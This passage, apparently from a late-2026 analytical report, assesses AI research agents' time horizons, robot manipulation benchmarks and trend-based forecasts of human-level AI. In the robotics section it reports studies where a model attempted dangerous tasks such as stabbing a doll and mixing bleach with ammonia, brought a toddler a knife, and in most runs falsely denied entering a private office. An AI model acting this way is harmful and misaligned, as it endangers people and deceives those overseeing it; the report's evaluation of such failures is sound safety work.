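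That would be a drastic change of habits in seven months, and there are signs that habits changed in the other direction. In September, OpenAI said that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks than before. If they had also begun to delegate harder tasks of the same length, the figures would understate the agents' progress. Giving each new model the same sample of old requests would separate the agents' progress from changes in what researchers ask them to do.

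### Ideas and the cost of checking

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea and said models had helped carry out those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

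This testimony comes from only a few employees and is hard to remember accurately, since in a long conversation it may be unclear who had an idea first. It is consistent with their other complaints. Infobae reports that some researchers think agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before using it at a larger scale. One of them still had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

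The same researchers value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. When OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

An agent that fails more than half the time can be worth that much if its failures are cheap to discover. Suppose a task would take a researcher a time *T*, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and explaining the task and checking the result take a time *c*. If a failed attempt leaves nothing useful, the researcher then does the whole task by hand, so delegation takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* on average. It saves time whenever

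$$c < pT$$

Delegating a three-hour task with a 46% success rate saves time if explaining the task and checking the result take less than 83 minutes. At March's 23% success rate, the limit was 41 minutes. Most people can check a repaired script in far less time than that. But a researcher may have to redo much of an analysis to find out whether it is sound, in which case the agent saves no time even when it is right. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

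Programmers outside the AI companies have the same problem. A repair that passes SWE-bench's hidden tests would still need approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code, before an open-source project merged it. Maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research. At that rate, a model that scores 80% on the benchmark would produce acceptable code for about 40% of the tasks.

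Maintainers send back plenty of human code too, so this result does not mean the models are 50 points behind people. Programmers usually revise returned code and resubmit it, and an agent could do the same. But maintainers still have to read the code to find these faults, which is work the automatic tests were supposed to save.

### Nine minutes, sixteen minutes or nine hours

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses workplace data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google published a chart much like OpenAI's when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show growth.

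For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending this rule to newer models gives estimates of about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's workplace figure, and about six hours, 41 times Google's. The gap is more than a hundredfold for the original version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates very quickly.

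Those nine hours are an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Models have improved since then, so the gap for current ones is probably larger, but each error of five ECI points would double or halve it.

A bigger difficulty is that the two sides may measure human time differently. METR's professionals start without background, whereas OpenAI's researchers work on systems they know well. If the time estimates for OpenAI's tasks reflect that knowledge, a 16-minute task there is more work than a 16-minute task on METR's scale. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals, but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold.

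A factor of ten would explain most of the gaps, reducing 33 to 3.3 and 41 to 4.1. If the typical difference between people, which ErnestScribbler put at a factor of 2.3, pointed the same way, the remaining gaps would be 1.4 and 1.8. Applying both corrections favours the benchmark, because ten is the top of the range and the corrections partly describe the same differences between people. A remaining gap of between three and ten seems more plausible than either 33 or none.

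The choice of an 80% threshold also matters a lot. METR's logistic curve has only two unknowns, so OpenAI's two success rates are enough to estimate it roughly. Tasks of two to four hours are plotted at 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours at 5.7, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints. In October, the odds of success fell from 0.85 at the shorter length to 0.54 at the longer one. The curve through these two points gives the following horizons for October, and the March horizons are calculated the same way.

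| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because he first adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards. The difference between the rows is more informative. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its new tasks but still fast, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam reports similarly slow growth at 80% between June and October, and takes it as evidence that performance on real work is falling further behind the forecasts. The difference in pace is much smaller in the 50% row.

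The 80% row is also the less reliable of the two. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes. Naam has better evidence than this rough curve, because OpenAI's charts cover more than two task lengths. But if difficulty changes as little between 2 and 30 minutes for research tasks as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's tasks, a slightly better agent could jump from nine minutes to 25, and the difference between Google and OpenAI would mean very little.

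Some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out. If 10% are, an agent that succeeds at 80% of the rest succeeds at only 72% overall. October's curve is at 80% at 16 minutes and falls to 72% at 32 minutes, so the agent would succeed at 80% of feasible requests at 32 minutes, not 16. If 20% are infeasible, the figure rises to 56 minutes. Naam has already allowed for ambiguous and unsolvable requests at OpenAI, as well as for faulty tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

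The size of that allowance is a matter of judgement. A good colleague who gets a vague request asks what the sender meant, or guesses correctly from what the team did last week. If an agent fails because it did neither, the failure should count against it. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so they don't test this ability, and that explains part of the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in the workplace.

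Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, which can distort the comparison in either direction. Explaining a ten-minute task to an agent may take longer than doing it, so people may delegate only the ten-minute tasks that are awkward or unfamiliar. That would lower the success rate on short tasks, which is where the 80% horizon lies. But researchers who have learned what agents are bad at will keep those tasks for themselves, making the success rate higher than it would be across all their work.

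Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's. Naam notes that METR and *AI 2027* had expected real tasks to go worse than benchmark tasks, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the gap and whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half. OpenAI's figures suggest slightly slower growth than that at 50% success and much slower growth at 80%.

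The relevant threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do. A researcher who can run four agents at once and throw away the bad results cares about the 50% horizon, which now exceeds two hours. A company that wants to leave an agent alone with its customers' data would need a success rate far above 80%.

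## Physical tasks in unstructured places

By the end of 2026, the best robotic systems could often move a solid object from one place to another in a room they had not seen before. They were slow, and they still failed at most jobs that need exact contact, soft materials or two hands working together. A researcher can discard a software agent's failed run and start another, but when a robot breaks a bowl, someone has to clean up before the next attempt. Cupboards also differ from kitchen to kitchen, and a robot gets no error message when it places a plate badly in the rack.

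### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, several AI researchers noticed that the skills people find easiest were the hardest to give to a machine. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to bring computers up to adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution, which had worked on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning for far less time.

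Parts of the paradox no longer hold. Machine vision improved enormously after 2012, and current models can name most of the objects in a photograph of a messy kitchen. Robots have also become better at walking. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, and every model walked it to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package. The Chinese developer X-Humanoid (2026) says that its full-size humanoid finished a real obstacle course in Beijing in April without human help, while most other entrants needed remote assistance, preset routes or someone to step in.

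GPT-6 Astra uses a lot of computation to reason, and its best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost more than $18,000. The paradox's other claim, that reasoning takes little computation, is therefore not true of this model, though it was true of a checkers program.

Moravec's claim has held up best for tasks done with the hands. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In one task, based on mahjong, the robot has to answer an opponent's tile with the matching one from its own collection. Astra chose the right tile in an episode the researchers describe, but it failed all 50 trials of the task, while a model trained specially for robots succeeded 90% of the time. Astra also failed every trial of tic-tac-toe.

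### How a robot clears a table

Suppose someone puts a two-armed robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and tells it to clear the table. Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, which can already tell a mug from a bowl, and then train it on recordings of robots at work.

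The model receives the instruction, the latest images from cameras on the head and wrists, and the current angle of each joint. It produces a short run of movements called an action chunk, which might contain 50 successive positions for every joint and last one second. Google's RT-2, an early model of this kind, wrote movements as tokens, much as a language model writes words. The company Physical Intelligence built its π0 model around a different method, flow matching, as Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, explain. In flow matching, the chunk begins as random numbers, and the network shifts it step by step towards a sensible movement:

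$$a_{\tau+\delta} = a_\tau + \delta\,v_\theta(a_\tau, o)$$

Here *a* is the whole chunk, *o* is the instruction and all the readings from the robot's cameras and joints, and *v* is the network's estimate of the direction in which to shift the numbers. The variable τ runs from 0, where the chunk is pure noise, to 1, where it is ready to use, so a step size δ of 0.1 means ten passes through the network. In training, the developer blends a person's demonstrated movement with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Because the model starts from random noise, it can pick one side if some people reached round a vase on the left and others on the right, whereas a model that averaged the demonstrations would hit the vase.

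The robot carries out the chunk of movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the model computes the next chunk. If the gripper has closed beside the mug, the new images show that it is empty, and the next chunk can move it back. During a chunk, the robot doesn't use new images. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, so a model that gets new images once a second may be unable to respond to a slip in time. Engineers can add a faster control layer beneath the model. In the humanoid company Figure's Helix system, a slow vision-language model passes its interpretation of the scene to a controller that runs 200 times a second.

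In September 2026, researchers began to report that Astra, a general-purpose model, could control robots even though they had given it no robot training. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra camera images and a software tool for moving the grippers. At each turn, Astra specified where a gripper should go, ordinary software worked out the joint angles, and the tool returned new images and the distance by which the gripper had missed its target. The experiment allowed no robot-trained model between Astra and the motors.

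These systems have been tested in unfamiliar kitchens only fairly recently. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that developers typically designed even the impressive recent demonstrations for one environment, often with training data from that place. The company built π0.5, a successor to π0, to work in entirely new environments.

### Where the attempt breaks down

Robots struggle to handle objects partly because they can hardly feel what they are holding. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at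 the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before the slip is visible. Most robots have to detect slips with a camera, and the gripper often blocks the view.

Objects also hide one another. In a RoboDojo task about putting tubes in a rack, the tube Astra was holding blocked one camera. Astra sensibly moved its other arm so that the wrist camera on that arm could see the rack, though the instructions had suggested using an idle camera this way. It still completed none of its 50 trials.

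Soft objects are even harder because they have no fixed shape to recognise or grasp. In Artificial Analysis's test, no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. The models did little better with dishes, only five of which ended up in the dishwasher rack across 90 episodes (ten per model).

Mistakes can also undo earlier work. Astra knocked over a tower of blocks it was building as it reached for the next block. Errors compound over the many steps of a task like clearing a table. A robot that handles each object correctly 90% of the time has a 28% chance of clearing twelve objects without a mistake. If every failure left the object in place and the robot could try once more, that chance would rise to 89%, but the robot cannot simply try again after knocking a cup onto the floor.

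General-purpose models are particularly slow at controlling robots. Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that tests robots, connected three models to a pair of inexpensive real arms and asked them to perform dangerous actions, such as stabbing a baby doll. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Astra's median attempt at the doll task took 107 seconds and 15 calls to the model, or about seven seconds per call. A person would need a second or two for the whole movement. Zhou and colleagues also found that Astra's delays hinder practical use.

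The same trials raise concerns about using such robots near people. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted the four tasks that didn't involve the doll in 158 of 160 trials, including putting a screwdriver in a toaster and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Fable refused all 20 requests to stab the doll, while Astra refused none.

A robot can also do harm when nobody has asked for anything dangerous. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation and answered in text. When they controlled a simulated robot instead, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers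 chose the situations to provoke failures, so robots in homes should not be expected to fail at these rates. But the models often failed because they misunderstood their surroundings, and a real kitchen is more confusing than a simulated one.

### Why robots have so little to learn from

Language models can learn from centuries of text that people wrote for other purposes, but almost nobody records the motor commands for clearing a table except to train a robot.

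The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), a contest in simulated household work, gave entrants 20,000 demonstrations of 100 tasks, a total of 1,950 hours. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 750 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. A hundred people who each recorded demonstrations for 1,500 hours a year would need 5,000 years to record that many hours. The comparison is crude, because an hour of robot recording contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, though most of its images are nearly the same as the ones before. The robot model also gets knowledge of mugs and bowls from the web, but it lacks experience of moving them.

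Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. This is the most direct way to collect the data the model is trained on, which is camera images paired with the commands that worked. It is expensive, and the demonstrations are limited by what the operator can feel and control. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson as saying that operators usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrists, have little control over individual fingers and get no sense of touch. Holson guesses from videos that the resulting precision is 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, which is one reason so many robot videos show this task.

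Simulation is much cheaper. A developer can run thousands of virtual kitchens at once, and the software can check whether the dish is in the rack, which provides the kind of verifiable reward that made models so good at mathematics. But simulators only approximate the physics of friction, cloth and liquids, and a robot may learn a grip that works because of an error in the approximation.

Human video is the most plentiful of these sources. Figure has announced plans to train its robots on first-person videos of people at work, and Tesla records workers folding T-shirts with five cameras mounted on helmets and backpacks. Video shows where the hands went but not how hard they pressed, and human hands differ from robot hands. Still, Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models become able to transfer skills from human video to robots as they grow. The company has also used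 reinforcement learning to improve its robots from their own attempts at real tasks, so a robot isn't limited to the skill of the person who taught it.

Some researchers are trying to record the missing forces. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT fixed a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer uses the robot hand to handle real objects, moving its fingers and feeling the forces at its joints, while sensors on it record touch.

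### What independent testers found

Researchers outside the companies that built the leading models have tested robots mostly in simulation, because real robots break and are slow to test. Zhang and colleagues say unsafe actions damaged equipment in their hardware trials. The table gives the best result in four tests, none of which let a person take over when the robot got stuck.

| Test | Setting | Best system | Full success |
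|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR 2025: 50 household tasks | Simulation | Robot Learning Collective's model | 12.4% of 500 trials |
| RoboDojo: 42 tasks with two arms | Simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% of 2,100 trials |
| Artificial Analysis: 10 tasks with a humanoid | Simulation | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% of 100 trials |
| Robocurve: 5 dangerous tasks | Two real arms | GPT-6 Astra | 62% of 97 attempts |

The tasks differ too much to compare the percentages across dates or systems. BEHAVIOR comes closest to housework. Its tasks take several minutes, and the robot may have to search several rooms, open cupboards and move many objects. Robot Learning Collective, the independent team that won the 2025 contest, reports that its model almost solved some tasks and failed all ten trials of others. NVIDIA's researchers came second with 11.4%. The contest also gives partial credit for each sub-goal, and the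 winner scored 26% on that measure, so the robots did a good deal of useful work in tasks they never finished.

The 2026 contest doubled the number of tasks. Its organisers planned to announce the winners on 4 November, but their site still showed no results on 17 November. The BEHAVIOR Challenge allows a model about one second of computing per simulation step, or almost 11 hours for the longest task, so even good scores wouldn't show that a robot was fast enough for a home.

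RoboDojo allows the most direct comparison between a general-purpose model and specialised ones. Astra scored 22.5%, higher than all 40 robot-trained models on the public leaderboard. The best of them, DM0.5, scored 19.3%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 6.9%. But Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the other models did not, and this may explain some of its three-point lead.

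The models also have opposite strengths that the averages don't show. Astra succeeded in 31% of the open-ended tasks and DM0.5 in 2%, but on tasks that demand precision, Astra succeeded in 4% and DM0.5 in about 17%. Astra arranged blocks to form the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while every robot-trained model did so in less than 5%. However, Astra built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best robot-trained model. Astra ranked first overall and understood the most instructions, but it would be a poor choice for handling anything fragile.

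Zhou and colleagues found the same split in more than 2,000 trials of their own. They designed tasks that are simple to understand but require exact alignment and a combination of turning and sliding. Astra completed 11.1% of them. On real hardware, it reliably picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it failed some of the more constrained tasks completely. On RoboDojo, they measured 26.9%, four points more than Zhang and colleagues. Their different harness may explain the gap, since *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study of Claude models in which results depended strongly on how researchers connected the model to the robot.

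Practice seems to help only with some tasks. In Artificial Analysis's test, each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra then played the toy piano, worked the abacus and fitted parts to a cart on a conveyor without failing in any of the ten new scenes for each task. These tasks need exact movements, but the objects are rigid and a program can repeat the movement once the model has found it. Attempts to load the laundry into the machine still failed after practice.

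Zhang and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing Astra one demonstration before it began. In a pilot study, *VICTR* (2026) gave Astra ten demonstrations and concluded that it plans well but that specialised models are still better at physical execution.

### What companies report

Developers generally report better results, but these are harder to interpret because the developer chooses the task and decides which attempts to publish. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that recombines skills from different tasks, for example to use new kitchen appliances. The model also folded T-shirts with an industrial two-armed robot, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding. The Decoder reports that it succeeded 80% of the time, matching experienced human operators who were controlling that robot for the first time. Transferring the skill to another machine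 is a real achievement, but the comparison understates how well people fold, because someone folding a T-shirt by hand almost never fails.

The wording of a request can greatly affect a model's success rate. In an experiment with an air fryer, π0.7 at first succeeded 5% of the time, according to BusinessGhana, and 95% of the time after the team spent half an hour improving the explanation. The low figure therefore understated what the model could do, but it may better reflect what a buyer would get, since few people will spend half an hour rewording a request.

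Robots already doing paid work often have people ready to step in. On Physical Intelligence's website, a partner company credits newer models with faster order packing and "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". A success rate from such a workplace means little without a count of how often people stepped in. Factories are easier for robots because engineers can have each part put in the same place every time. Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant. That is evidence of endurance at one repeated job, not of general skill.

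Google says that its Gemini 4 Argon model taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a game of tossing beanbags at a board. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a university project, comes closest to the kitchen example. It connected Astra to a humanoid with a library of ready-made skills, such as picking things up and opening drawers, and a memory of where it had seen things. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered the coffee bags in one place, threw away cartons that had gone off and fetched medicine that was out of view. The demonstration shows that the system can do these tasks, but not how often it succeeds, which a householder would want to know.

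### Driverless taxis as a comparison

Forecasts of household robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Driverless cars also arrived later than forecast.

A Stanford car drove itself along a 132-mile desert course in 2005, and Google began its own self-driving car project in 2009. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis within about a year, but it did not. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities, always within set areas.

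Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless cars, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They reported that the driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo was studying its own cars, but the difference is too large to come from small choices in the method. The study covers too few miles to compare deaths, because American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles.

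Driving is easier than housework in several ways that have little to do with intelligence. A car has to avoid hitting things, while a kitchen robot has to handle them. A driving system mainly controls steering and speed, but the humanoid in Artificial Analysis's test has 29 joints. Traffic laws also govern everyone on the road. An uncertain car can often slow down and stop, but stopping may not make a robot safe if it is holding a full saucepan. People produce driving data whenever they drive a car with cameras. The company can also choose which streets to serve, whereas a household robot would have to work in each buyer's kitchen.

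Driving is the easier problem, and it took more than a decade to get from Google's first cars to a public service, so a general household robot within two or three years would be surprising. The comparison is imperfect, because today's developers start with models that can recognise nearly every object on the street and follow a spoken request, which the engineers of 2009 did not have. Those models could save robot developers years on everything except physical contact with objects.

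### Will today's humanoids learn dexterity?

Brooks thinks the current approach will fail at the contact. He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But he argues that in each case, earlier engineers had already found a form for the data that kept what people need and discarded the rest. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener must hear. Cameras and image formats keep neighbouring points together, as the eye does, and writing had already turned speech into symbols. Touch has no comparable form, and nobody has a standard way to record, store or replay it. He therefore thinks that a company that trains on video is collecting the wrong data, and that more of it won't help.

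Brooks also objects to what the robots learn. Most systems learn to choose each action directly from the current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity, and he calls the belief that they will soon do human manual work "pure fantasy thinking". Investors were still putting billions of dollars into humanoids in February 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids will supposedly soon take over most jobs. He also has decades of experience building humanoids and selling robots to factories.

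The opposing case is that robot learning has begun to improve with scale, as language models did. Zhang and colleagues gave an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, the same tools as Astra, and it succeeded in 0.9% of trials. Astra succeeded in 22.5%, without a sense of touch or any task-specific training by the researchers. Physical Intelligence's models have progressed from working in places like those in their training data to working in new homes, and then to attempting new tasks. Touch may not need an enormous dataset of its own, because when Zhou and colleagues gave Astra readings from touch sensors, it used them to correct its movements.

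So far, though, Astra has improved most on tasks that depend on understanding the request, where Brooks's argument applies least. It still succeeded in only 4% of the precision tasks. An improvement between two models is also much weaker evidence than the language-model researchers had. They could show errors falling smoothly across many sizes of model and dataset before they spent money on the next model.

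Holson proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off their own hand. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence responded with a post on the "Robot Olympics", in which it said it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model (giving it extra training for them). This is evidence that current machines can do such tasks, but it doesn't resolve Brooks's complaint that robots master one task and then can't do the next.

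Even the match experiment fits both views. The woman with numb fingertips was slow and clumsy, as Brooks says, but she lit the match using sight and the remaining feeling in her hand. Fingertip touch may therefore matter more for speed and reliability than for whether the task is possible. However, she had learned to handle small objects over a lifetime with full feeling, and no robot trained on video has had that experience.

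A decisive test would keep the robot the same and vary its training data. Researchers would train one model on video and ordinary teleoperation, and another on the same number of hours with force and touch recorded, then repeat the training with ten and a hundred times as much data. Independent testers would try the models in homes that no developer had seen, on unannounced jobs such as buttoning a shirt or scrubbing a greasy pan. Nobody would help the robot remotely, and the testers would time people doing the same jobs for comparison.

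If the video-trained model kept approaching human success rates and speed as the data grew, Brooks would be wrong about touch. If it levelled off while the other model kept improving, he would be right, and the companies filming their workers would have to start again with different equipment. If both levelled off, the hardware might be at fault. Brooks says no one has yet built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and better training data would not solve that problem.

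## Forecasting by extending trends

To forecast by extending a trend, a forecaster picks a quantity that has grown regularly, decides what level of it would amount to human-level ability, and calculates when the trend will reach that level. The usual precedent is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. It did for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which compares METR's chart with Moore's. But in 1975 Moore revised his predicted doubling time to two years. A forecast that still assumed yearly doubling after 1975 would have been 32 times too high by 1985, even though growth was still exponential.

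Moore only had to predict how many components a chip would hold, but people forecasting when AI will match human cognition must also say what level of the quantity they project would be enough.

### Extending METR's line

If a time horizon is now *H*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches a target *H*\* is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. METR added the last model on its Time Horizon 1.1 chart, Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. To get from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours, the horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, or 3.4 doublings. The table starts from May 2026 and uses both the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues published in November and the older seven-month doubling time.

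| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months: May 2027 | 24 months: spring 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months: June 2028 | 49 months: June 2030 |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 44 months: January 2030 | 86 months: July 2033 |

The starting value of 16 hours is out of date by December 2026. Seven more months at the fast rate would have raised it to about 60 hours. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. At the fast rate, a starting value of 35 hours in November grows to a working month in July 2027 and a working year in August 2028, only two months later than in the table.

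The starting value matters little because it sits inside the logarithm, whereas the doubling time multiplies the whole logarithm. Here is how the 25-month wait for a working year changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|
| Doubling time of 7 months | 24 months longer |
| Target of a career | 19 months longer |
| Horizon on real work a tenth of the measured one | 12 months longer |
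| 80% success, starting from Mythos Preview's 4 hours | 7 months longer |
| Starting horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 4 months either way |

The factor of 2.3 is ErnestScribbler's estimate of a systematic error in the human timings, and the factor of ten is the upper end of the plausible gap between METR's tasks and research at OpenAI. Neither factor changes the forecast date as much as the choice between two doubling times that METR has published. Sampling error in the rate also affects the date. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and the two ends of that interval give dates a year apart for reaching 2,000 hours.

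### Does the line stay straight?

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data on models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off at a ceiling, because the data showed no slowdown. Without one, a tiny change in the early points can move the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

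The growth rate has already changed once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which it argued developers could not keep scaling up so quickly, and predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed when METR measured it again in November.

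A related trend rose faster than predicted. Researchers had measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT). From data up to April 2026, they predicted that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly saturated the tasks. Its full range runs from 8 minutes, which would still be well ahead of the prediction, to an hour.

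OpenAI has published a possible explanation. The company released figures for how well its models predict text they have not seen, before any reinforcement learning. The measure is the average surprise per token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A model that gives the right next token a higher probability has a lower *L*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* how *L* hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. If these results are right, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, and pretraining then started to contribute again. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it tested on little text.

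A capability trend can therefore look smooth while one source of progress replaces another. Moore's law continued in much the same way, through a series of different manufacturing techniques. The trend need not end when one technique is exhausted, but forecasters cannot tell from the past slope whether another will follow.

### Training compute and the biological anchors

Before anyone had measured time horizons, the most detailed forecast of this kind was *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It was based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she made six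 estimates, which she called anchors, based on the human brain and its evolution.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations before adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
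| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The three "horizon" anchors have nothing to do with METR's time horizons. They multiply the computation a brain-sized network does per second by the number of examples it needs, and by the seconds of experience that each example takes:

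$$C = f \times D \times H$$

A network learning to recognise a good sentence gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a company may have to act for a year before anyone can tell whether it did well. Each piece of feedback would then require a year of computation.

To convert the number of operations required into a date, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the number of operations required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP. Her median date was about 2050.

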